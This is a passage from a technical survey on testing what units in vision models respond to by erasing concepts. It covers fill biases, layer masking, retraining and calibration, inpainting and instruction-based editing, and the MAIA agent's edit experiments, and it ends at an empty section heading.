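Convolutional networks need a complete grid, so Balasubramanian and Feizi hide the region again at every layer, a method they call layer masking. Before each convolution, they fill a band just inside the region's border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, working inwards until the band is as wide as the filter. This removes the sharp step that activates edge filters. After the convolution, they update the mask, counting an output as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and the next layer ignores the other outputs. When the network finally averages each channel over the grid, they divide by the visible share of the grid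 so that the hidden region doesn't lower the average.

They removed 16 by 16 squares from ImageNet photographs in the same three orders that Jain's group used. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal, from none to the whole image.

| | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
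| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey fill, removing squares at random does more damage to the model's predictions than removing the most important squares first, so the lost content can't be the only cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the important squares lie next to each other and form a block, while random squares form a maze. With layer masking, removing the most important squares first does the most damage, as it should.

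Layer masking requires a new version of every layer in the network, and it isn't always the best choice. Some training recipes paste grey shapes over images to make networks more robust. For a ResNet-50 trained this way, average accuracy with grey or black fill was at least as high as with layer masking, although the network still relied on the shape of the mask for some classes. It therefore helps to know how a network was trained before choosing a fill.

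### Retraining the network or correcting its output

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, instead made blanked-out images familiar to the network. Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the result. If accuracy falls, the cause can't be that the network has never seen blanked-out images. They trained five networks for each method and each amount of removal, so the benchmark takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues used a simpler version, training a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the squares blacked out, which greatly reduced its missingness bias. One such training run took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

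Retraining also has problems that more computing power won't solve. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that relies on one of two closely correlated features. If someone deletes that feature and retrains, the new model will use the other and do just as well, which wrongly suggests that the first feature didn't matter to the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent bias in ROAR scores linked to how blurry an attribution map is.

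Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network alone and correct its outputs. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean images. If p(c) is the share of clean images that it assigns to class c, and p′(c) is the share of masked images, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

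bias = Σ p′(c) · ln( p′(c) / p(c) )

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network labels half of a set of clean brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the shares stay the same. Because it looks only at the shares, it misses errors that cancel out. If masking turned every "tumour" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumour", the bias in this example would still be zero.

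The correction, MCal, replaces the network's raw outputs z, one number per class, with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. MCal fits W and b on pairs of clean and masked images, so that the corrected output for the masked image matches, as closely as possible, the class that the network predicted for the clean one. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum, and in one series of tests every fit took at most five seconds. MCal fits a separate correction for each amount of masking, from none to 15/16 of the image.

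Tests of MCal covered three sets of medical images with a vision transformer, as well as text and tables. On one of the image sets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.097 for filling with the mean colour and 0.150 for hiding the patches from the attention layers. Retraining also worked well, with a bias between 0.0007 and 0.027 on the three image sets. MCal often beat retraining, but a version of MCal with a single correction for all amounts of masking typically did worse than retraining. MCal didn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

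Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the output, which a simple correction can remove. Their evidence comes from medical tasks. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, W would need about a million numbers, and they warn that it may then work only on the images used to fit it.

### Measuring a hidden unit's own response to masks

Most of these results concern class predictions. A hidden unit doesn't predict a class, so measures such as flipped answers and class shares don't apply to it. Token dropping and layer masking still work, because they change what each layer receives and a researcher can read any unit from the same run. Retraining doesn't help, because channel 1564 of a newly trained network doesn't correspond to channel 1564 of the old one. MCal doesn't help either, because it adjusts the outputs and leaves the hidden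 activations unchanged. Fitting a similar correction to the unit itself would push the masked activations back towards the clean ones, removing part of the drop that the test is meant to detect.

A unit's response to being masked is nevertheless easy to estimate. The procedure that follows is the author's adaptation of the random-removal experiments of Jain and colleagues, not a published method. The researcher covers the bow tie with a rectangle and records the activation change Δ. Then they cover K other places in the same photograph, one at a time, with a rectangle of the same size, shape and fill that doesn't touch the bow tie. The average change over these random masks is

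B = (1/K) · Σ [a(x with mask k) − a(x)]

and the estimate of the bow tie's own effect is Δ − B.

In an invented example, a unit has an activation of 9.0 on a portrait. A black rectangle over the bow tie lowers it to 3.0, so Δ is −6.0. Nineteen random rectangles lower it to 7.6 on average, so B is −1.4 and the estimated effect of the bow tie is −4.6. If covering the bow tie lowers the activation more than any of the 19 random rectangles does, a rank test gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, for this image. With 99 random masks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To combine several images, the researcher can put each image's Δ and B into the paired test used for control edits.

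A unit's response depends most on the middle of its receptive field, so random masks in the corners of the picture will usually make B too small. It is better to place them about as far from the centre as the bow tie is. Some masks will also cover a face or a hand, so B mixes the effect of the fill with the effect of losing other content. Masks over a blank wall remove very little content, so the change they cause comes almost entirely from the fill.

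The researcher can also check whether masks generally raise or lower a unit's activation. To do so, the researcher masks a few hundred ordinary photographs at random and computes the mean activation difference of Kopf and colleagues, with the masked copies as the concept images and the originals as the controls. If the unit's activation averages 0.64 on the masked copies and 0.40 on the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.60, the result is +0.4. The masks themselves raise this unit's activation, perhaps because it responds to straight edges, so blanking out a bow tie will understate any fall caused by removing the tie. If the result is negative, falls will look larger than they are.

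Masking random regions won't reveal that a fill resembles the concept only where the concept usually appears. For example, a black rectangle looks rather like a bow tie at a man's throat, but not on a wall. To check for this, the researcher can put the rectangle on portraits of men with open collars. If the activation rises, black is the wrong fill for this unit. It also helps to repeat the removal with the eight colours that Jain and colleagues used for LIME. If the activation falls by 6 with black and 5 with yellow, the colour hardly matters. If it falls by 1 with black and 6 with yellow, the unit is probably responding to the black rectangle much as it does to the bow tie.

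## Filling the erased region by inpainting

*Inpainting* fills the erased region with plausible content from a generative model instead of a fixed fill. If a researcher masks out a bow tie, the generative model might paint a plain shirt front, and the result looks like an ordinary photograph. This reduces missingness bias, although Sridhar and colleagues warn that generated replacements can introduce artifacts. The researcher also gives up control over what replaces the bow tie.

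### From a phrase to an edit pair

The researcher first has to find the concept in the photograph. *Visual Jenga* (Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros, 2025) uses Molmo, a vision-language model that marks a point on each object, and then SAM 2, a segmentation model that turns each point into an outline. For a single named concept, a detector such as Grounding DINO can locate the object that matches a phrase like "bow tie", and the segmentation model can then outline it. Mistakes at this stage affect the final image. In one *Visual Jenga* scene, Molmo missed the third of three glasses, so it stayed in the picture. In another, SAM 2 outlined only a monitor's screen, so the monitor stayed too.

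The researcher then turns the outline into a mask and enlarges it, because a tight mask leaves a fringe of the tie's pixels. Most current generators also work on a latent grid with one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels, and a mask that cuts through a cell leaves part of the tie in it. Enlarging the mask by 8 pixels in every direction covers every cell that contains any of the tie, but also removes some of the collar.

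An inpainting model fills the masked region, and the researcher pastes the original pixels back everywhere else:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · G

Here x is the original image, G is the generated one, and M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. After checking that the tie is gone, the researcher runs x and x′ through the vision model and calculates the change in activation.

Automatic checks can reject many edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes objects with an instruction-following image editor. It discards an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the object, as outlined by Grounding DINO and SAM. Only 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another passed all the filters. Three people then judged 60 of the surviving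 edits, and in 93.3% of their judgments the object had been removed correctly. The overlap filter only tests whether the change is in the right place, so a bow tie replaced by a different bow tie could pass it.

The same study had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything. A vision-language model's answer probabilities still shifted by 0.035 on average, more than a third of the 0.096 shift when the editor removed an object. This experiment measured the whole model's answers, not a hidden unit's response.

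### How the model uses the visible pixels

The new content has to fit its surroundings, so a diffusion model needs the visible part of the photograph at every step. One method works with any latent diffusion model. At each step, the model proposes a slightly less noisy latent for the whole picture, and the program overwrites the part outside the mask with the original image's latent, noised to the same level:

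z = m · z_gen + (1 − m) · (α · z_orig + σ · ε)

Here z_gen is the model's proposal, z_orig is the encoded original, m is the mask shrunk to the latent grid, and ε is random noise. The numbers α and σ set how much of the original and how much noise the step should contain. The next step starts with the correct surroundings, and the model removes noise from the hole to match them. *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on locating AI-edited regions in photographs, describes this method as widely used.

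The alternative is a model trained for inpainting. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer FLUX.1 Fill. Both take the masked image and the mask as input channels in addition to the noisy latent.

The second design has an advantage for a removal test because it encodes the image with the bow tie already masked out. The overwriting method encodes the complete original, so latent cells well outside the mask contain information about the tie, which may lead the model to paint another one. Bradbury and Zhong (2025) calculated in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* that each latent cell in the FLUX encoder depends on a region 217 pixels wide, even without counting the encoder's attention layer, which connects the whole image.

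### Changes outside the mask

In a latent diffusion model, the decoder rebuilds every pixel of an image, including those the researcher didn't mean to change. Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel, into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. Wang and colleagues found that compressing and rebuilding an image loses fine detail and shifts its colours, and that the colour shift grows with each repetition, so editing an image repeatedly increases the shift.

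Combining original and generated cells causes further errors, because the decoder doesn't decode each cell separately. Bradbury and Zhong calculated that one cell can influence a region 536 pixels wide in the decoded image. On a 256-pixel image, about half of the influence fell within 16 pixels of the cell and 90% within 105 pixels.

To measure the damage, they combined pairs of images under a mask, once in latent space and once in pixels, and compared the results. With hard-edged masks on 1,024-pixel images, the ordinary latent method had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 28.4 decibels, or a typical error of about 10 brightness levels out of 255. A small network they trained to combine the cells properly reached 35.7 decibels, or about 4 levels. The ordinary method's error was largest at the edge of the mask and faded slowly on both sides.

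Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask removes all the changes there, so changes to the wallpaper behind the man can't affect the unit. But it creates a border between pixels from a decoder and pixels from a camera. Wang and colleagues describe seams in brightness, saturation and hue along this border, and trace them partly to the encoder and decoder and partly to a mismatch between generated and real latents. The photograph's fine grain also changes at the border, because the decoder doesn't reproduce it faithfully. A unit that responds to edges or fine texture could react to the seams or to the change in grain.

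Retraining the decoder is one remedy for the step in colour at the edge of the mask. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) retrains it because the standard decoder learned only from complete images, not from combinations of two latents. Wang and colleagues give the decoder the visible pixels as an extra input. In training, they distort an image's colours and have the decoder restore them to match the visible part. Blurring the edge of the mask is easier, but it only spreads the step in colour over more pixels.

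A researcher can also measure how the unit responds to the seam by encoding and decoding the original photograph, without generating anything, and pasting the masked region of this copy into the original. The resulting picture has a similar seam and the same loss of grain but still contains the bow tie. The activation change on this control edit shows how much the decoder contributes, although it doesn't include the effect of the mismatch between generated and real latents.

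### What changed when generated fills replaced grey

Researchers were already using inpainting to explain vision models before diffusion models became the usual image generators. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, defined a classifier's response to an image with region r missing as an average over everything that could plausibly be there:

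p(c | x without r) = E[ p(c | x without r, x̂) ]

Here c is a class, x̂ is a possible content for the region, and the average runs over the contents that a generative model generates given the visible pixels. Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's prediction when a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier kind of image generator, fills in all the others.

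Chang and colleagues compared GAN inpainting with mean-colour, blurred and random fills on a ResNet. One test crops the image to the pixels marked as important and checks whether the classifier still recognises the object. Lower scores are better, and go to small crops that the classifier recognises confidently. The GAN scored −0.021, and the three simple fills scored between 0.73 and 0.84. But the GAN's maps of important pixels were worse at locating the whole object, with an error of 57.0%, against 50.8% to 53.1% for the simple fills. They had expected the maps to fit human-drawn boxes poorly, because the maps mark only the few pixels that matter.

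Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put a GAN inpainter into three existing explanation methods. They first tested how well it erased objects. They used it to fill in the outline of the bird in 1,000 photographs, then had a classifier predict the species.

| Content of the bird's outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
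| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting erased more of the evidence than blurring or grey fill did. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it also disrupts the classifier, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that noise removed the evidence most cleanly.

A better test is to cover a part of the image that shouldn't affect the prediction. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel square over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the square was outside the object's bounding box, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average with grey fill and by 0.04 with inpainting. They also looked at the randomly masked images that LIME uses. With grey fill, the classifier put about 20.5% of them into three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly over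 the classes.

Inpainting also made LIME's heatmaps more consistent between random batches, although grey LIME was more stable on images of birds and medium-sized objects. The gains in locating objects were small, with LIME's error falling from 28.05% to 26.55%.

Agarwal and Nguyen disagreed with Chang's group about which part of the image to fill. FIDO, the Chang group's method, keeps a small part of the object and uses a GAN to fill in the rest. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the same GAN to fill in the background around 50 birds, it added feathers and beaks, because it had been trained to complete images that were mostly visible. Removing the bird and filling the hole from the background worked much better. Similarly, when testing a unit, an inpainter is likely to redraw the concept if it fills a large hole surrounded only by pieces of that concept.

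### When the model paints the object back

An inpainting model can put the erased object back, even when the hole is small. *ObjectDrop* (Winter, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model fills the hole with content that is likely given the visible pixels. If the mask fits tightly around a cup, the cup's shadow and reflection are still visible, and a cup is the most likely thing to have cast that shadow. A mask large enough to hide every trace of the cup also hides much of the table, which the model then has to generate as well.

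Wang and colleagues give other reasons why inpainting models restore the erased object. These models are often trained on photographs with an object masked out and a caption for the whole picture, so they learn to restore objects even when the caption doesn't mention them. The shape of the mask is another clue to what was erased, as it is with fixed fills, and so are similar objects nearby. If one man's bow tie is erased from a wedding photograph, for example, the other men's bow ties suggest what was there.

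*DORS* (2026), a removal method for crowded scenes, suppresses the influence of similar objects nearby. It often removes the target but can leave its shadow or reflection, because the method doesn't handle them. A remaining shadow can also cause a new object to appear, as in one *Visual Jenga* scene where a strong shadow led Adobe's Firefly, a commercial image tool, to replace an object it should have removed.

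Inpainting can make a correct hypothesis about a unit look wrong if it repaints the object or leaves its shadow behind. If the inpainting model replaces one bow tie with another, a bow-tie unit's activation barely falls. A leftover shadow may also keep the activation high, and whether that is evidence against the hypothesis depends on whether the concept includes the shadow.

The model may also invent something unrelated. Suppose a researcher removes a dog from a sofa to test a unit labelled "dogs", and the model paints a cat there. If the unit actually responds to cats as well, its activation stays high, and the researcher may conclude that the dog didn't matter. To make such inventions rarer, Wang and colleagues guide the generator with a masked autoencoder, a network that predicts the hidden part of an image with the smallest possible squared error. Its prediction is roughly the average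 of all plausible fills, so an object that appears in only a few of them washes out. The average is too blurry to use as the fill itself, so it replaces the text prompt as guidance. They describe the effect as reweighting the possible fills:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ · d²)

where d is a fill's distance from the average prediction and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Fills far from the average become much rarer.

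### Photographs taken before and after a removal

Winter and colleagues trained a model on pairs of photographs taken before and after an object was physically removed. Professional photographers took a picture with a camera on a tripod, removed one object, and took the picture again with everything else unchanged. They produced 2,500 pairs for training and later another 100 for testing. The second photograph shows how the scene really looks without the object and its shadow.

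On the test pairs, an ordinary inpainting model's output had a PSNR of 21.2 decibels against the real second photograph. Training the same model on such pairs raised this to 23.2, cutting the typical error by about a fifth, from roughly 22 brightness levels to 18. The public Stable Diffusion inpainting model improved from 19.2 to 21.4. Without this training, the model replaced the object with a similar one and left the original's effects on the scene. The results began to look good after about 1,000 pairs.

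An object's shadow lies outside the object's mask, so pasting back the original pixels everywhere outside that mask restores the shadow. The researcher needs a second mask that covers both the object and the area where its shadow was, and should paste back only the pixels outside it. Winter and colleagues' model also takes the object's own pixels as input, which helps with transparent objects and careless masks, but in a unit test those pixels could leave traces of the concept in the fill.

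Insertion was harder than removal because the model has to create a shadow instead of deleting one, and 2,500 pairs weren't enough. Winter and colleagues ran their removal model on a large collection of photographs and kept 350,000 in which the object had visibly affected the scene. They pasted each object back without its shadow, trained a second model to restore the original photograph, and then trained it on the real pairs. It reached 21.6 decibels on the test set, compared with 20.2 without the 350,000 synthetic pairs and 19.5 for AnyDoor, an earlier insertion tool. They warn that the shadows can look realistic but fall in the wrong direction.

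Later work has mostly moved to video and collected far more data. *EffectErase* (2026) trains one model on both removal and insertion, using 60,000 paired videos that cover 366 object classes in 443 scenes. Some of the videos are camera recordings and others come from a 3D graphics engine.

*EffectLearner* (2026) lists ways an object can affect a scene: shadows, reflections, light that the object emits or blocks, distortion seen through transparent material, duplicates in mirrors, and physical traces such as ripples and dust. Most of these also occur in still photographs, so the list is useful for checking a removal. *BeyondMasks* (2026) tests whether removal tools erase such effects, using 180 videos that each come with a clean recording of the background. Its cases include 46 translucent effects, 38 from light sources and 37 physical ones.

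### What the scene implies

Even a flawless fill depends on the rest of the picture. Bhattad and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat on a table. When they masked the cat and filled the hole repeatedly with Stable Diffusion, many different objects appeared. When they masked the table, the model produced another table nearly every time, because the cat has to sit on something.

They turned this into a score for how freely the contents of a hole vary:

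diversity = 1 − (mean CLIP similarity) × (mean DINO similarity)

CLIP and DINO are networks that convert images into lists of numbers. Each similarity compares a fill with the original object and is averaged over 16 fills. An object with a high score can be removed without making the scene implausible, so the program removes the highest-scoring object first. In 668 pairs of objects in indoor photographs, the higher-scoring object was the right one to remove first 91.3% of the time. This is weak evidence for the score, because always removing the smaller object was right 90.1% of the time. On 56 complete scenes, the program removed everything in a sensible order in 40, compared with 24 for the smallest-first rule.

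Removing a concept by inpainting therefore compares it with whatever is likely to fill the region. For a bow tie, that may be a plain collar, a long necktie or another bow tie. Chang and colleagues' average includes all of these because it describes a classifier with no information about the region. Testing a hypothesis about a unit requires images without the concept, so the tester has to discard fills that contain it.

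The difference can be large. In an invented example, a unit's activation on a portrait is 9.0, and the researcher inpaints the bow tie region 16 times with different random seeds.

| Fill | Number of fills | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain collar | 9 | 2.0 |
| Long necktie | 4 | 5.0 |
| Another bow tie | 3 | 8.5 |

The mean activation change over all 16 fills is −5.0. Testing whether the unit responds to bow ties requires excluding the three fills with new bow ties, which gives −6.1. Testing whether it responds to neckties of any kind requires excluding the long neckties too, which gives −7.0. The activations on the long neckties suggest that the unit responds to them to some degree. The researcher should sort the fills before looking at the activations, and report how many of each kind there were. Measuring the unit once on an average of the 16 pictures would not work, because networks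 aren't linear and the unit's response to the blurred average can differ from its average response to the separate pictures.

Inpainting sometimes can't remove a concept, however many fills the researcher tries. For example, the inpainting model might put a table under the cat in every fill. Masking the cat as well would let the model paint an empty floor, but then a drop in the unit's activation could come from losing either the cat or the table.

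## Removing and adding concepts by written instruction

An inpainting model changes only what lies inside the mask, so the researcher has to outline the concept and guess how far its shadow reaches. In *instruction-based editing*, the researcher instead gives a model the photograph and a sentence such as "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt", with no mask. The model locates the tie and determines what else has to change with it. But it generates the whole image again, so the rest of the image isn't guaranteed to stay the same.

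### Learning to edit from generated pairs

An editor of this kind learns from triples of a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Few such triples existed, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, generated them with two existing models. To generate the text, they first wrote an instruction and a new caption for each of 700 image captions, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on the results. Given the caption "photograph of a girl riding a horse", GPT-3 could produce the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". They collected 454,445 text examples this way.

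The image generator Stable Diffusion then drew a picture for each caption. Two similar captions often give two unrelated pictures, and even "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may show quite different cats. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt makes the two pictures more alike. Attention weights link the words of a caption to places in the picture, and the technique reuses the weights from one picture when generating the other, for a share p of the denoising steps. A small edit works with a high p, but turning a horse into a dragon changes the outline and needs a lower one. Brooks and colleagues couldn't tell the right p from the text, so they generated 100 pairs for every pair of captions, each with a random p between 0.1 and 0.9, and filtered them by a score:

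directional similarity = cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(c′) − E(c) )

Here x and x′ are the two pictures, c and c′ are their captions, and E is CLIP, which encodes both text and images. The score is high if the pictures differ in the same way as the captions. Without this filter, the trained editor preserved less of the original image. With a smaller training set, it could make only subtle or stylistic changes.

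A pair can pass the filter even if the clouds behind the dragon also changed a little, so the editor learns from some examples with stray changes. Removals are particularly unreliable. One of the hand-written examples turns "painting-of-forest-and-pond" into "painting-of-forest" with the instruction "Without the water," but the image generator can still draw a pond when the caption doesn't mention one.

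### Two guidance scales

The editor is Stable Diffusion with extra input channels for the original picture, and it reads the instruction where Stable Diffusion would read a caption. At each denoising step it predicts the noise in the current latent. InstructPix2Pix makes this prediction with different inputs and combines the results:

ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s_I · [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T · [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

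Here e(I, T) is the predicted noise when the model receives the image I and the instruction T, and ∅ stands for a withheld input. To train the model to work without an input, Brooks and colleagues withheld the image in 5% of the training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in another 5%. The bracket after s_I is the change in the predicted noise when the model is given the image, and the bracket after s_T is the further change when it is also given the instruction. If both scales are 1, everything cancels except e(I, T), the ordinary prediction.

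Raising the text scale s_T makes the edit stronger, and raising the image scale s_I keeps more of the original layout. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5. When they held s_T at 7.5 and varied s_I from 1.0 to 2.2, edits that stayed more similar to the original image agreed less with the instruction.

Suppose that, in a unit test, an instruction to remove a bow tie changes the predicted noise by 0.40 in a latent cell on the tie and by 0.02 in a cell on the wallpaper. With the text scale s_T at 7.5, these changes become 3.0 and 0.15. Lowering s_T to 1 would leave the wallpaper almost unchanged but might not remove the tie. A high text scale therefore removes the concept more reliably but also disturbs the rest of the picture more.

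Brooks and colleagues adjusted the scales for each picture, which is sensible when the aim is a good-looking edit. In a unit test, however, a researcher who can see the activations might choose the scale that gives the expected fall in activation. It's safer to set a rule in advance, such as using the lowest text scale that removes the bow tie, and to have someone who hasn't seen the activations apply it.

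Some side effects make the edited image look more natural. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a photograph of a lake, the editor also drew ripples on the water, and when they added a city skyline, it also drew the skyline's reflection. A unit that responds to rippled water would become more active when the boats appear, and a researcher might mislabel it "boats". Other side effects come from social patterns in the training data. Brooks and colleagues found that instructions to make people look like doctors or flight attendants reproduced correlations between profession and gender, so an edit meant to change a uniform might also change a face.

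The editor also can't change the viewpoint, and it has trouble counting objects or swapping their positions. It sometimes changes the image far too much or can't isolate the object named in the instruction.

### What newer editors do differently

Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Instruction-based Image Editing*. They trace a move from GANs to diffusion models and to autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, and they credit much of the recent progress to language models and vision-language models.

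These models can be used to repair the training data. Automatically generated instructions often don't match the change between the two pictures, so *SuperEdit* (2025) has a vision-language model compare the pictures and rewrite the instruction. For example, the instruction might be "remove the hat" when the coat also changed colour. If the new instruction mentions the coat, the editor no longer learns that removing a hat changes coats. *SuperEdit* also trains on contrasting instructions. On the Real-Edit benchmark, it scored 9.19% better than SmartEdit, an earlier editor, with a thirtieth of the training data and a model 13 times smaller.

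Another change is in how the editor encodes the original picture. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model family that encodes it twice, using a vision-language model to extract what the picture shows and an autoencoder, the kind of compressor that other latent diffusion models use, to preserve its appearance. Training also includes reconstructing the input picture, which gives the model direct practice in leaving things unchanged. For testing a unit, that skill matters more than how well the editor handles artistic styles.

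### MAIA's experiments on units

MAIA, built by Rott Shaham and colleagues, was the first interpretability agent to use such edits on units of a vision model. It runs on GPT-4V, a vision-language model, which writes short programs using a list of Python functions it is given. The computer runs each program and returns the unit's activation on every image, with the most active region highlighted. GPT-4V then revises its hypotheses and writes the next program.

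The functions cover the steps a human researcher would take. One retrieves the photographs that activate the unit most, another generates images from text with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and another edits images with InstructPix2Pix. Two more pass images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which describes them or summarises what they have in common. This copy isn't given the current hypothesis, so its descriptions are less likely to be biased towards it. The last function records the results.

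In MAIA's published code, the editing function generates an image from a prompt such as "a dog standing on the grass", then edits it according to an instruction such as "replace the dog with a lion". Both images are therefore synthetic. This avoids the problem that the photographs that activate a unit most lose activation under almost any edit. However, the generated image may activate the unit only weakly, in which case removing a concept can't lower the activation much, and the unit may respond differently to real photographs.

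MAIA added a bow tie to a face, generated images of bow ties in unusual settings, and compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child. This comparison tests whether the unit responds only when a person wears the bow tie, which adding one to a face can't show.

Another of MAIA's edits added antelope horns to a horse, an image unlikely to appear in any photograph collection. The activation should rise if the unit responds to horns and change much less if it responds only to the whole antelope. The project page presents experiments like these as excerpts chosen to demonstrate the tools, so they don't show how often such edits work.

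InstructPix2Pix often made MAIA's requested edits incorrectly. It failed to remove objects, removed the wrong ones, or changed too much or too little of the picture. It had particular trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with changes defined by their position relative to other objects. These failures sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description. MAIA's instructions therefore recommend "replace ... with ..." or "change the color of ..." instead of "remove". For the bow tie, they recommend "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt". Failures still occurred, but this wording specifies what should replace the tie.

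MAIA's instructions tell the agent to update its hypotheses only if the activations are higher than in previous experiments. This is a weakness because removing a concept should lower the activation if the hypothesis is right, and an unexpectedly small fall is a reason to doubt it. An agent that follows this rule literally will keep seeking stronger responses and may ignore the results of its removals. In one published failure, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a unit more than any of its top photographs did. It then stopped experimenting and gave the unit an overly specific description based on that one image.

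### Synthetic units with known concepts

Nobody knows for certain what a real unit responds to, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units. Each combines Grounding DINO with SAM. Grounding DINO looks for a named concept in the image, and its confidence serves as the unit's activation.

The artificial units come in three types. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. An "or" unit responds to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and if both are present its activation is the mean of the two confidence values. A conditional unit responds to one concept only when another is also present, such as a dog only when there is a leash.

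Even correct edits can mislead on such units. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a car, and the detector's confidence is 0.8 for the dog and 0.4 for the car. A dog-or-car unit that averages the two has an activation of 0.6. Removing the car raises it to 0.8, although the unit does respond to cars. Real units needn't average, but the example shows that a rise after a removal doesn't always refute the hypothesis. With the conditional unit, removing the leash switches off the response just as removing the dog does, so a test that uses only removals could lead to the label "leashes". Adding a leash to a picture without a dog shows that this label is wrong, because the activation stays low.

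MAIA, MILAN (an older method that captions the images that most activate a unit) and human experts each described the artificial units. The experts were interpretability researchers who used the same tools as MAIA but labelled only a quarter of the units. For each comparison, ten crowd workers saw the true concept next to two descriptions and chose the better match.

| Comparison | Share of trials won by the first method |
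|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against experts | 53% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% |

MAIA's near-tie with the experts is encouraging, but the artificial units cover only concepts that the detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that this excludes units that respond to edges or to patterns such as the spokes shared by bicycle wheels and flowers. The judgements rate the finished descriptions, so they don't directly evaluate the individual edits.

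### How much the editing tool contributed

For real units, Rott Shaham and colleagues checked whether a unit's description predicts its activations on new images. GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate the unit and for unrelated images, and a second copy of GPT-4 matched each description to the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator then produced the pictures. The table gives the average activation on the best-fitting pictures, including those for descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, which labels units from a fixed list of words without running experiments.

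| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO transformer | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA clearly beat CLIP-Dissect only on DINO. The gap was small on the two convolutional networks, and when each unit's activations were scaled by that unit's own range, the two methods scored 1.90 and 1.89 on the CLIP network. In these cases, experiments seem to add little to a good label from a word list, at least by this measure, which scores a description higher when it produces stronger responses and doesn't test what a unit ignores.

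The results also varied by layer. In the first group of residual blocks in ResNet-152, units' average activation was 0.78 on images matching MAIA's descriptions and 0.69 on unrelated images, so the descriptions had almost no predictive value. In the last group, the averages were 7.10 and 1.74. An editor that removes nameable objects is poorly suited to testing units that may respond to edges or colours.

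In a separate experiment, people read a unit's description and tried to pick which of four image sets activated it most, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With MAIA's descriptions, they were right 78.5% of the time for ResNet-152, 65.2% for CLIP and 67.4% for DINO. With the expert descriptions, they were right 85.5%, 69.6% and 81.2% of the time, respectively. Accuracy was lowest with MILAN's descriptions for all three models.

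Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA with some of its tools removed, on the quarter of units that the experts had labelled. With only the top photographs, the average activation on matching images was 3.53 for ResNet-152, 1.48 for DINO and 2.34 for CLIP. With only generated images, the averages were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. Replacing Stable Diffusion with a better generator, DALL-E 3, gave 4.64, 1.88 and 4.34. They conclude that MAIA works best with both real and synthetic images, and that the quality of its tools limits its performance.

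None of these settings removes the editing function alone. When MAIA had only photographs, it lost both generation and editing, and the comparison between generators is about images made from scratch. The appendix has no test that separates the two functions. A version of MAIA that could generate images but not edit them might have done as well as the full version.

### OpenMAIA, SAIA and other agents

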